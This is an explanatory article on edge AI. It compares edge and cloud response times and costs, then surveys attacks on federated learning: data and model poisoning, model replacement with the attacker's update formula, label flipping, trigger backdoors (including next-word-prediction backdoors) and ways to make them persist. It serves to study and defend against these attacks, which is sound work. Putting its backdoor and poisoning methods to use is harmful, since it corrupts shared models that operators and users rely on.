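The edge saves a lot of time in some places. In *How Cloud Edge Infrastructure Improves Round-Trip Time*, Lionta compared round-trip times to the big cloud companies' regions and to their nearest edge locations, using measurements from May 2023. For the 80th percentile of measuring devices, the edge saved 29 ms in Greece, which had no cloud region of its own, but less than 3 ms in Germany. These savings are upper estimates because Lionta timed the trip to the point where traffic enters the company's network, and that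 point may not have a server that can run a model.

A large ratio between cloud and edge travel times can mean a small saving, so *PM-Dedup* (2025) does not necessarily contradict these findings. It analysed an earlier dataset of 8,456 users and 6,341 edge servers and found that even the fastest cloud location took 6.9 times as long to reach as an edge server. In Lionta's figures for Bulgaria, the median trip to the cloud took 16 times as long as the trip to the edge, but the difference was only 21 ms. That saving matters in a fast video game but hardly at all when the model needs two seconds to answer.

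### Waiting at small sites

A busy server adds waiting time, which rises steeply as the server fills up. If requests arrive at random and vary in how much computing they need, the average wait at a single server is about

$$w = s \, \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the time the server is busy. The edge server in the example needs 60 ms per image. When it is busy half the time, an image waits another 60 ms on average, and at 80 percent the wait is 240 ms. Either wait is longer than the 30 ms that the camera saves by using a nearby server.

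This affects cloud servers less because many of them share one queue. Ali-Eldin and colleagues compare the two arrangements to lines at a bank. If each teller has a separate line, one slow customer holds up everybody behind them while another teller may be idle. With a single line, the next customer goes to whichever teller is free.

They tested the effect on rented Amazon servers running an image classifier. Five edge sites had one server each and were 1 ms from the users. The cloud had five identical servers in one place, farther away. They then raised the number of requests until the edge became slower than the cloud:

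| Round trip to the cloud | Load at which the edge's average response became slower | Load at which its slowest 5 percent of responses became slower |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 40% | 25% |
| 25–30 ms | 60% | 40% |
| About 54 ms | 85% | 61% |
| 80 ms | Close to 100% | 75% |

An edge server can take on less work before it loses its advantage when the cloud is closer. The percentages apply only to that classifier, which could handle just 13 images per second on each server. Waiting time is proportional to computing time, so with a model that needs 5 ms per image, a server that is busy 61 percent of the time adds a wait of only about 8 ms. However, the test favored the edge by using edge servers as fast as the cloud's.

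A second server at each site helps a great deal. With two servers per site and ten in a cloud 25 ms away, the edge remained faster than the cloud until the load reached about 85 percent. Busy sites can also pass requests to less busy sites nearby, though those requests then travel farther.

### Dividing a model between device and server

The upload was the largest part of the response time in the camera example. Dividing the model between device and server, as split learning does for training, can shrink the upload. For inference, the idea goes back to Neurosurgeon, a system that Kang and colleagues described in 2017. It estimated how long each layer would take to run on the phone and in the data center, and how long the data would take to send at each point where the model could be divided. It then chose the best division for the current network speed, which could mean running the whole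 model on the phone or in the data center.

Suppose the camera needs 40 ms for the first few layers, and their output is 1 megabit instead of 8. The upload then takes 20 ms. With a 10 ms round trip and 45 ms for the remaining layers on the edge server, the total is 115 ms, half the original 230. These figures are again invented, and the saving depends on the output being smaller than the image. Early layers often produce more data than they take in, and splitting the model there makes the upload slower than sending the image.

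Language models are a particularly bad case, because the values inside the model take up much more data than a typed question. Wu and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on an edge server with one graphics card. The device was a small Nvidia computer of the kind used in robots. They measured the time until the first token (a word or part of a word) and the time for each token after that.

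| Arrangement | First token (ms) | Each later token (ms) | First token on a poor network (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model on the edge server | 73 | 41 | 85 |
| First of 32 layers on the device, the rest on the edge server | 367 | 104 | 1,276 |
| Small model on the device drafts, large model on the edge server checks | 613 | 64 | 2,692 |

The setup with the whole model at the edge sent 0.4 kilobytes to the server before the first token, while the divided model sent 2.3 megabytes, nearly 6,000 times as much. A 64-token answer would take about 2.7 seconds with the whole model and 6.9 seconds with the divided one.

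In the third arrangement, speculative decoding, the small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. This can speed up generation in a data center. But the version Wu and colleagues used has to send 6.3 megabytes of internal values back to the device before drafting begins, though other versions may need to send less. On these results, the reason to divide a language model is to keep the typed text on the device, and doing so adds a lot of time.

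### Language models served whole from the edge

Even when the whole model runs at the edge, computation takes up most of the response time. Of the 73 ms that Wu and colleagues measured, the network accounted for less than 6 ms. Moving the same model to a cloud 40 ms farther away would add about 40 ms to a 2.7-second answer, as long as the tokens stream back without pauses. A cloud chip that saved 1 ms per token would more than offset that delay. Wu and colleagues did not test this directly, because their main comparison did not include a cloud server.

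*Drones that Think on their Feet* describes a 2025 test in which models used camera images to help a drone decide where to land. A model on a local computer took 8.6 seconds on average. Two cloud models were faster, at 3.8 and 7.2 seconds, but a third, GPT-5, took 25.8. The models are now old and differed in size and quality, but in this test the choice of model clearly mattered far more than the distance to the server.

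Edge servers also have too little memory for the largest models. At the usual precision, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes for its parameters alone, while a data center GPU with 80 gigabytes can't hold that much (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models*, 2026). Each conversation in progress takes up additional memory. An edge operator can use a smaller model, but it will make more mistakes. Wu and colleagues compared the 8-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one on simple science and everyday reasoning questions. The smaller model produced its first token in 50 ms, compared with 75 ms for the larger one, but it answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90 percent.

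Sharing the server also adds delays. Servers process several people's prompts together to make better use of the chip. *Goodput Maximization for Large Language Model Edge Inference* (2026) therefore counts two waits, one until the system assigns the request to a server and another until the rest of the group's prompts arrive.

### What the edge costs

The clearest financial saving is in long-distance traffic. Three hundred high-resolution cameras, each producing about 600 gigabytes a day, would send 180 terabytes a day to the cloud. An edge server that counts the vehicles and forwards only the totals would remove nearly all of that traffic from the long-distance links. The amount saved depends on who owns the links. A city with its own fiber pays little for extra traffic, but a company that pays by the gigabyte would save on every camera.

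The video must still reach the edge server. According to Ookla, fewer than half of mobile operators provide the 20 megabits per second of upload speed that demanding AI applications need. One such camera produces almost three times that, so it would need a cable, stronger compression or its own computer.

Against this saving, the operator must pay for many small sites that are idle much of the time. Ali-Eldin and colleagues show why with a standard rule for random arrivals: to cope with most peaks, a site needs capacity for its average load plus twice the square root of that load. For $\lambda$ requests per second in total, divided evenly among $k$ sites, this gives

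$$C_{\text{cloud}} = \lambda + 2\sqrt{\lambda} \qquad C_{\text{edge}} = \lambda + 2\sqrt{k\lambda}$$

With 100 requests per second, one cloud site needs capacity for 120. If 25 edge sites share the same work, each receives 4 requests per second and needs capacity for 8, or 200 altogether. The edge operator therefore buys two thirds more hardware than the cloud operator and uses half of its total capacity on average. At 10,000 requests per second, when every site is busy, the same 25 sites need only 8 percent more capacity than the cloud. Real demand is less evenly spread because people and traffic move around during the day, so the true difference is probably larger.

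Mohan and colleagues add that a cloud company saves on construction, maintenance and security by keeping many servers in one building. An edge operator has to send a technician to each site and protect it physically. Idle servers also draw power, so spare capacity raises the energy bill. A mobile device may use less energy with a nearby server than with the cloud, since it spends less time waiting for a reply. Ali-Eldin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a nearby server cut a device's energy use by up to 42 percent compared with the cloud, but that experiment did not test a heavily loaded server.

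The benefit of moving a service closer can shrink quickly. Moving the power-line service from Sweden to eastern Norway cost 14 percent more and saved 31 ms. Moving it from there to the edge saved another 3 ms, but Telenor had not published a price. Base stations that already contain AI chips for radio processing, as in Nokia's platform, could make the move to the edge cheaper if the chips have spare capacity.

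### Tasks that benefit

The evidence is strongest for continuous video from fixed cameras, such as traffic monitoring. The cameras produce a lot of data, the useful result is small, and the edge server can be on the same wired network. Mohan and colleagues listed traffic cameras among the few applications for which the edge reduces both delay and bandwidth use. They also included cloud gaming, but a year later Corneo and colleagues concluded that existing data centers could already support it for most of the world's population.

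Interactive services also benefit in places far from a data center. Mohan and colleagues found the largest potential gains in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia, although new cloud regions would help there too. *New Kids* (2026) found that, for users spread across many countries, platforms with many small sites responded faster than those running in a single region.

The case for edge servers is weak for chatbots, whose answers take seconds to compute, and for sensors that send a few numbers a minute. The most demanding applications may not be able to use a server at all. A virtual reality headset has about 20 ms to respond to a head movement before the wearer risks feeling sick. The display takes about 13 ms of that, leaving about 7 ms for the network and all the computing. The network delay alone was longer than that in every mobile market that Ookla measured.

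## Why does learning at the edge give attackers more openings?

Training at the edge changes who can influence the model, because no single operator controls all the data and machines. Six properties of this arrangement help attackers, and several of them also make the edge useful.

### Six properties that help attackers

In federated learning, the server receives model updates but not the data behind them, so it cannot check whether a camera's trucks are labelled "truck", or whether the camera has any footage at all. A device can even send an update that no genuine training would produce, which is known as model poisoning. Pooling raw data avoids much of this problem. ECCO's server, for example, receives every frame and labels it itself. Someone could still stage misleading scenes in front of a camera, however. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and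 colleagues, 2025), uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels.

Edge learning involves many participants, and operators often vet them weakly. Many cheap devices have weak or fixed passwords, according to *The Security and Privacy of Mobile Edge Computing* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), and the Mirai malware took control of as many as 400,000 devices. One attacker can also pose as many devices in a Sybil attack, which *3D Guard-Layer* (2025) lists among the threats to edge AI. In the network of AI agents that *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) examined, each message was labelled with its origin but carried no cryptographic proof of it. Weak vetting is avoidable, though. A city that installs its own cameras knows how many there are and can give each one a secret key.

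Uncompromised devices can send very different updates because they collect different data, so a malicious update can look like one that is merely unusual. Suppose ten cameras with equal amounts of data each report a value for $w$, the number of waiting cars per lane. Nine report 2 and one reports 6. The correct average is 2.4 if the tenth camera watches a busier road, but 2 if an attacker has falsified its report and only the other nine should count. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any fixed rule for combining them gives the same answer, which must be wrong by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases.

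The unavoidable error grows with the share of attackers and with the differences among honest devices. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) concludes that no meaningful guarantee is possible unless those differences have a limit. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that when the differences are small, training can still reach the exact solution despite some attackers.

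The same paper describes an attack that involves no abnormal updates. Five of 25 participants copied the updates of one honest participant, which gave its data too much influence. Under this attack, a model trained with a filter that picks the update most similar to the others reached 90 percent accuracy when every device had similar data, but only 37 percent when the data differed. Plain averaging, with no filter, still reached 93 percent.

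Edge hardware is easier for strangers to reach than servers in a data center. A data center has guards and locked doors, while a camera hangs on a pole and its edge server may sit in a roadside cabinet. Oesch and colleagues warn that software and communication protocols extracted from one device can help an attacker target the rest.

Small machines have little capacity to spare for security. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites an earlier survey that found TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites, too demanding for the tiny chips used in TinyML. Less demanding protections, such as checking the software's signature at startup, remained practical. Phones and edge servers can easily run TLS, but a server with only enough hardware for inference may struggle to test every update it receives. According to Wang, Yuan and colleagues, designers also give up some security for speed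 in services that must respond quickly.

Finally, edge models change too often for anyone to examine every new version by hand. ECCO, for example, retrains a model whenever a camera's scene changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in software that detects attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain it on data from the running plant because normal readings drift over time. An attacker who feeds in false sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a later attack.

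Frequent retraining is dangerous in the cloud too. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, who poisoned it, and the company withdrew it within a day. Attackers also tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails. Vassilev and colleagues still consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. Federated learning, however, gives every participant a little of that control.

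### Attack points from sensor to deployed model

NIST's taxonomy considers the attacker's goal and timing, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows. The table applies the taxonomy's names to the path that data takes through an edge system. It lists NIST's numbers without their common prefix, "NISTAML".

| Point | What an attacker can do | NIST name |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Alter a scene or signal so that the model gives a wrong answer | Evasion (.022) |
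| Sensor | Stage scenes that will become training examples | Clean-label poisoning (.012) |
| Device | Corrupt stored examples or their labels | Data poisoning (.013) |
| Device | Train the model to respond to a secret trigger | Backdoor poisoning (.023) |
| Device | Send a crafted update | Model poisoning (.011, .026) |
| Link | Read, change or block messages | Outside the taxonomy |
| Edge server | Alter the group's model | Model poisoning (.011, .026) |
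| Edge server | Reconstruct data from the devices' updates | No exact match |
| Cloud | Supply a pretrained model with hidden faults | Supply-chain model poisoning (.051) |
| Deployed model | Copy the model by questioning it | Model extraction (.031) |
| Deployed model | Find out whether a person's data was used in training | Membership inference (.033) |
| Deployed model | Send inputs that waste time and battery power | Energy-latency attack (.014) |

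Model poisoning has two numbers because it can harm availability (.011) or integrity (.026).

The NIST taxonomy is least suited to attacks between the device and the edge server. It leaves attacks on networks and computers to ordinary cybersecurity, but Wang, Yuan and colleagues consider the radio link one of the weakest points in a mobile network. NIST also limits its privacy category to attacks on finished models. An edge server that searches updates for private data during training therefore fits no category exactly, although "data reconstruction" (.032) comes close.

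A device that takes part in training can help an attacker carry out a backdoor attack, which, according to Vassilev and colleagues, is the only kind that requires control of both the training data and the later input. For example, an attacker who controls one camera in the training group can alter its training data, then alter the later input by putting a sticker on a passing truck.

Learning at the edge can also give attackers more knowledge of the model. A customer of a cloud service usually sees only the model's answers, which NIST calls black-box access. A device in federated learning receives the entire model every round. NIST would call this gray-box access, because an attacker using the device knows the model's parameters but not the other devices' data. Tang, Hu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Securing Image-Centric Edge Intelligence*, consider such access a more serious threat. The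 advantage is partly convenience, since recent black-box methods can typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. But an attacker who has the model can also test an attack privately, without sending the operator suspicious queries.

### Why group size matters

Suppose five edge servers each have ten devices, and all the devices hold equal amounts of data. Each device supplies a tenth of its edge server's model, and each edge server supplies a fifth of the cloud's model, so one device supplies a fiftieth of the cloud's model. If that device reports a parameter that is 5 too high, the edge server's average rises by 0.5 and the cloud's by 0.1.

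| What the attacker controls | Share of one edge server's model | Share of the cloud's model |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 10% | 2% |
| Six devices in one group | 60% | 12% |
| One edge server | 100% | 20% |

The device's share of the cloud's model would also be 2 percent if all 50 devices reported directly to the cloud. But with edge servers, each device also contributes to a local model, where its share is five times as large. Every device in the group trains from that local model until the cloud next aggregates. An attacker who captures an edge server has as much influence as one who captures ten devices, because the attacker can discard what the server's devices send and report anything to the cloud.

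Small groups are also easier to take over. Defenses that filter updates generally assume that most of them are legitimate. If 50 devices report directly to the cloud, an attacker needs 26 for a majority. If the devices are split into five groups of ten, the attacker can control three of the five edge servers with only 18 devices, six in each of three groups. They must be the right devices, but this may not be hard for someone who breaks into cameras on the same street, since those are likely to share an edge server.

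The shares also depend on honest reporting, because the server relies on each device to say how many examples it has and weights it accordingly. If nine devices truthfully report 100 examples each and the tenth claims 900, the tenth gets half the weight in the edge server's model. A limit on how many examples a device may claim would prevent this. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) recommends a similar limit, on the size of local datasets, to reduce the amount of poisoned data.

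They also tested how hierarchy affects attacks by simulating 100 devices under 20 edge servers, with five devices each. In one attack, up to ten devices reversed the sign of every parameter they sent. This did less damage with edge servers than when the devices reported directly to a single server. Backdoors, however, succeeded more often when the system had edge servers, and more often still with a second layer of them. Placing the malicious devices within range of two edge servers strengthened the backdoors further.

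The paper reports that when ten of the 20 edge servers reversed the signs of their models, the error rate rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on the two easiest image collections. This is weak evidence that a system can tolerate captured edge servers, because the result is hard to believe. If half the servers send roughly the negative of what the other half send, the average should be close to zero and the model nearly useless. Perhaps the attack affected only part of the training.

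### Does keeping data local make the edge safer?

Several surveys present the edge as the safer choice. Xu and colleagues argue that local processing effectively protects privacy, whereas hackers or companies might extract personal data that users upload to the cloud. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* says that edge processing has a smaller attack surface (fewer places to attack) and offers greater security and confidentiality. The paper on AI agents is mainly about the weaknesses of running them at the edge, but it also notes that a fully local system sends no data outside.

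The best argument that learning at the edge is safer is that there is no central store for an attacker to breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data center holding footage from 50 cameras has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year. If each camera stores its own footage and also has a 2 percent chance, the expected loss is the same, one camera's footage a year. But one breach of the data center exposes footage from all 50 cameras, while losing all of it from separate cameras in one year is practically impossible if the breaches are independent.

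That benefit assumes that cameras are as hard to break into as a data center and that breaches are independent. If cameras are easier to break into, the expected loss is higher at the edge. If they share a password or a software flaw, the breaches are no longer independent. The Verkada breach, for example, exposed many customers' cameras at once.

The claim about a smaller attack surface comes from a review that covers inference but not training. It is reasonable for inference, because a phone that only runs a fixed model cannot corrupt anyone else's model. When devices train a shared model together, any one of them could be used to attack it. Tang and colleagues say that keeping images local improves security "to some extent", but that training itself becomes open to attack. People usually assume that training on a central server is trustworthy. Ferrag, Friha and colleagues (2023), in *Edge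 Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things*, similarly say that edge learning keeps data private but is vulnerable to tampering.

These positions are compatible, because keeping data local helps confidentiality but makes integrity harder to protect. Improving one can weaken the other. For example, secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that protects the devices' data by letting the server learn the sum of their updates but no single update. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) points out that this also limits the server's ability to look for malicious updates.

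An attack that overloads a central cloud can disable many services at once, according to *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026). An attack on one edge server affects mainly the area that server covers, but a server with a few GPUs is much easier to overload.

### How poisoning web data differs

Cloud training also uses data from strangers. Developers of large models collect text and images from the web, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to corrupt this data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses from which developers download the content. An attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and replace its content. The other method targets Wikipedia, whose official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order. An attacker can insert false text shortly before an article is copied, so that the text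 enters the dataset even if editors soon remove it.

In the simulation by Alqattan and colleagues, backdoors succeeded more often in the centrally trained model than in the federated ones. But the central server trained on the devices' poisoned data without trying to clean it, which gave up the main advantage of having the data in one place. The comparison therefore shows that pooling data without checks is dangerous, but not that a careful cloud operator is more vulnerable to backdoors.

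Web poisoning and edge poisoning differ in these ways:

| | Web data in the cloud | Federated learning at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Who can interfere | Almost anyone who can publish online | Anyone who controls a participating device or server |
| What the attacker controls | Training examples | Training examples or the update itself |
| What the operator can inspect | Every example | Updates, or only their sum |
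| Attacker's likely share | A tiny part of a huge collection | A tenth of the edge server's model in the example above |
| Feedback for the attacker | Usually none until the model is available | A new copy of the model every round |

The most important difference is probably that an attacker who controls an edge device can choose the numbers that enter the average, whereas someone who poisons a web page can influence the model only through what it learns from that page. The attacker can also check the next model to see whether the attack worked, and then adjust. A cloud operator who discovers poisoned pages can delete them and train the model again. An edge operator can exclude a suspicious device but cannot look through its data to find out what went wrong.

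Edge learning does have the advantage that it can limit who takes part. A group of four hospitals, for example, can check each member's identity and hold it responsible, so the group may well face less risk of poisoning than a company that trains on the open web, where anyone can edit a source such as Wikipedia.

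## How can a few devices corrupt the shared model?

An attacker who controls a few devices can change their training examples and let them train as usual, which is called data poisoning, or send crafted updates from them, which is called model poisoning. The attacker may want the model to fail in general, or may want to plant a backdoor, which makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

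| | General damage | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Give the examples random labels | Label trucks that carry a certain sticker "car" |
| Model poisoning | Reverse the sign of every number in the update | Send an update that turns the shared model into a backdoored one |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sorted the best-known attacks and found that attackers mostly use model poisoning to cause general damage and data poisoning to cause particular mistakes. Several of the strongest backdoor attacks combine poisoned data with a manipulated update.

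### Why a plain average has no protection

Ten devices with equal weights each send an update for one parameter. Nine are honest and send +1. The attacker controls the tenth and wants the average to be −1, so the ten updates must add up to −10. The honest updates add up to 9, and the attacker therefore sends −19:

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + (-19)}{10} = -1$$

With $N$ devices, an honest average of $h$ and a target of $a$, the attacker sends

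$$x = Na - (N-1)h$$

This equation always has a solution. Adding honest devices only means that the attacker must send a larger negative number, which is −199 with 100 devices. A real model has millions of parameters, but the attacker can choose the entire model by doing the same calculation for each one.

Edge servers do not change this. In the earlier example of five edge servers with ten devices each, a single device can still make the cloud's average −1 by sending −99 while every honest device sends +1. Its own edge server's average is then −9, and the average of −9 and four values of +1 is −1. To make only its own edge server's average −1, the device needs to send −19.

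Data poisoning has much less effect on the average, because the device still trains normally and its update stays at an ordinary size. If the poisoned examples lead the tenth device to send −1, the average falls only from 1 to 0.8. The attacker would need six of the ten devices to make the average negative. But −1 is much less conspicuous than −19, which a server could easily spot if it looked at each update.

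### Model replacement

To calculate −19, the attacker had to know what the other nine devices were sending. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker no longer needs this knowledge late in training. They called their attack "model replacement".

In their version of federated averaging, $m$ of the $N$ devices take part in a round. Device $k$ sends the update $u_k$, and the server changes the shared parameters $w_t$ as follows:

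$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta_s}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{m} u_k$$

The server's learning rate, $\eta_s$, sets how far the model moves in each round. The attacker controls device $m$ and has trained a backdoored model with parameters $w^*$. Setting $w_{t+1} = w^*$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$u_m = \frac{N}{\eta_s}\,(w^* - w_t) \; - \; \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} u_k$$

The first term is the change the attacker wants, multiplied by $N/\eta_s$ so that averaging doesn't shrink it. The second term cancels the honest updates. In the example with ten devices, $N/\eta_s$ is 10, so the first term is −10 and the second subtracts another 9.

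The attacker has both models and can calculate the first term if the multiplier is known, but the second term depends on the other devices. Early in training, all devices are learning the same basic patterns, so their updates point in similar directions and add up to a large sum. An attacker who ignores that sum and sends −10 gets an average of −0.1 instead of −1.

Later in training, the model has nearly converged, meaning further training hardly improves it. The honest updates now reflect the quirks of each device's data and mostly cancel out. If five honest devices send +0.1 and four send −0.1, the attacker's −10 brings the average to −0.99, almost exactly the target.

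Backdoors planted late in training also last longer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the same backdoor at different points in a training run of 10,000 rounds. Large updates from honest devices soon overwrote backdoors from the very early rounds, while those from after round 1,000 tended to stay for a long time. If a system keeps training after release, an attacker has many late rounds to choose from.

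The multiplier does not have to be exact, since a smaller one still partly replaces the shared model. In tests where full replacement required a multiplier of 100, smaller ones still gave high success rates. However, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic than poisoning a model slowly over many rounds.

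### Label flipping

Label flipping, the simplest form of data poisoning, requires no knowledge of the model. The attacker relabels every example of one class on a device as another class. The device then trains normally and sends an update computed correctly from mislabeled data.

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues tested this in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) with 50 simulated devices, five of which took part in each of 200 rounds. The devices had similar data from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. On the malicious devices, every photograph of a dog was labeled "cat".

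| Malicious devices | Share of dogs the model recognized |
|---|---|
| None | 69.2% |
| 10% | 61.3% |
| 20% | 43.8% |
| 30% | 19.7% |
| 40% | 0% |

With 40 percent of the devices malicious, the model recognized no dogs, yet its overall accuracy across the ten classes fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 percent. Misclassifying every dog should alone have lowered accuracy by about 7 points, so the model must have improved on other classes. It probably recognized more cats, since it now labeled more animals as cats. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily mistake the drop for an ordinary fluctuation.

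The attack did little lasting harm if it stopped early, because later training by honest devices could repair the model. It worked best when malicious devices took part often in the final rounds.

A newer variant targets factories that use image recognition to find defects. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator to produce pictures of one class already labeled as another. These are less conspicuous than poisoned examples with ordinary flipped labels. On average, the attack's success rate was 83.97 percent higher than that of earlier attacks, while accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87 percent. A factory would probably notice a fall close to that limit.

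### Backdoors with a trigger

Label flipping makes the model fail on every dog, whereas a backdoor stays hidden until an input contains its trigger. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish artificial triggers, such as a white square in the corner of an image, from semantic triggers, which are natural features such as a car's green color. A semantic trigger can be more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to alter the input, so any passing green car activates the backdoor.

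To plant a backdoor, the attacker trains on two sets of examples at once. The clean set $D$ has correct labels, and the backdoor set $B$ contains the trigger and the attacker's label. Training looks for parameters that make the total loss small:

$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} L(x,y) \; + \sum_{(x',y') \in B} L(x',y')$$

The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary inputs, so that the operator notices nothing, and the second trains it to make the mistake. The two goals hardly conflict, because a neural network usually has more than enough parameters to learn a rare exception. Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger to which the model gives the attacker's label.

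Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran the first backdoor experiments with model replacement. In the image test, 100 simulated devices trained a small network on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a chosen feature as birds. The feature was green paint, racing stripes, or a striped wall in the background, and only the attacker had pictures of such cars.

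One malicious device, taking part in one round, raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100 percent without changing accuracy on other images. Data poisoning alone failed completely under the same conditions. When malicious devices could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1 percent of the devices worked as well as data poisoning with 20 percent. For each feature, however, the image test used 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so it shows little about how the backdoor would work on other green cars.

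The second test was closer to a phone keyboard. It trained a model to predict the next word using posts by 83,293 Reddit users, treating each user as a device and selecting 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular phrase with a particular word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". By controlling only eight users, the attacker achieved an average success rate of 50 percent over 100 rounds. With random selection, those eight users would take part only about once between them in that time, so a single successful round must have had a lasting effect.

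According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning would need 400 users to do equally well, but the results section gives 2.5 percent of users, or about 2,000. Even on the lower figure, model replacement needed at least 50 times fewer devices.

### Splitting the trigger among devices

An attacker who controls several devices can also split a backdoor trigger among them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distributed backdoor in which the trigger is a pattern with several parts, and each malicious device adds only one part to its training images. One device might add a short bar in the top-left corner, and another a bar beside it. All of them give the altered images the same wrong label. When the server averages the updates, the shared model learns to associate each part with that label. The attacker later shows the model the complete pattern, which no device had in its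 training data.

Xie and colleagues compared this with a single attacker who used the complete pattern. They tested both attacks on loan records and three image collections, keeping the total number of altered pixels about equal. On MNIST's handwritten digits, four devices planted their parts one after another in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, while the single attacker acted only in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the distributed backdoor still succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the single attacker's.

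An experiment compared a split trigger planted by four attackers with a complete trigger planted by one. Many researchers concluded that splitting a trigger makes a backdoor stronger, although the number of attackers had also changed. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of distributed and coordinated backdoors and found that none had compared a split trigger with a complete one planted by the same attackers. They then made that comparison in 875 training runs.

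The number of attackers turned out to matter most. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration, by averages of 7.5 to 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with both versions equally well tuned, changed it by anywhere from −16.5 to +18.5 points. When Lian and colleagues repeated the original design on CIFAR-10, they obtained these results after 100 rounds of honest training:

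| Attack | Success rate compared with one attacker acting once |
|---|---|
| Four attackers, one part of the trigger each | 8.5 points higher |
| Four attackers, complete trigger each | 22.8 points higher |

A single attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of the four attackers with the complete trigger. The advantage Xie and colleagues reported therefore seems to come mainly from poisoning the model four times.

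Splitting the trigger does help in some cases. When Lian and colleagues placed the parts in the four corners of the image instead of close together, the split trigger worked better than the complete one on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of traffic signs. They also found that when attackers had trained on the separate parts, a single part typically worked 86 percent as well as the full trigger, compared with 19 percent when they had trained on the complete pattern. Someone could therefore fool a street camera with only a piece of the sticker showing.

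### Why backdoors fade and how attackers make them last

After the attacker stops, honest devices continue to train the model on data without the trigger. This training does not reinforce the backdoor, and each update may change the parameters the backdoor depends on, so it can fade. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier ability as it learns a new one.

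As a rough illustration, if honest training undoes a fixed share $r$ of the attacker's change in every round, the share left after $t$ rounds is $(1-r)^t$. After ten rounds, about 11 percent of the change is left if $r$ is 20 percent, and about 90 percent if $r$ is 1 percent. The attacker therefore wants to alter parameters that honest devices rarely change.

How long a backdoor lasts depends partly on its trigger. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the one for green cars. They suspected that green cars look more like the honest devices' own images, so ordinary training overwrites what the model learned about them. Backdoors with common phrases also faded faster than those with unusual ones.

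*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that chooses which parameters to alter. A few parameters usually account for most of the change in each round. The attack identifies these from the previous round's update and plants the backdoor in the others. The researchers tested it on next-word prediction with 8,000 simulated Reddit users, ten of whom took part in each round, while the server limited the size of each update. Once the attacker stopped taking part, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 percent after 11 rounds, while the Neurotoxin backdoor stayed above 50 percent for 67. That result was especially strong. Across ten tasks, the paper claims more generally that the method can double how long a backdoor lasts.

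The attack in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) uses overlapping triggers instead. It divides the trigger pattern into four parts and gives each malicious device a different combination of them, so it requires 14 devices. Lian and colleagues report that 120 rounds after the attack, its success rate was still 99.5 percent on MNIST, 79.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 57.8 percent on traffic signs.

Most of that persistence probably comes from having 14 attackers. In tests of a similar scheme on CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues found that going from one attacker to 14 added 58.2 points after 100 honest rounds, while the overlapping combinations added another 9.1. Claims about durability generally deserve some caution, because 12 of the 19 studies in their review never measured the backdoor during purely honest training.

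### Poisoning without coordination: PCDM and XFED

Two attacks published in 2026 are designed to do general damage to the shared model. In both, each malicious device works alone, but one attack poisons the data and the other poisons the update.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PCDM*, simulated a base station that trains a model with 100 wireless devices, such as smart cameras. Twenty devices took part in each of 200 rounds, and between 5 and 30 percent of all devices were malicious. The attacker could change a malicious device's data but not its training procedure, and knew nothing about the other devices.

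Each malicious device trains a diffusion model, which generates images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. As the model removes the noise, the device adds a small shift that distorts the features of the generated images. The device then replaces its real images with these, keeps the correct labels, and trains on them as usual. The generated images are meant to be realistic enough that the device's updates look normal, while still teaching the shared model slightly wrong features.

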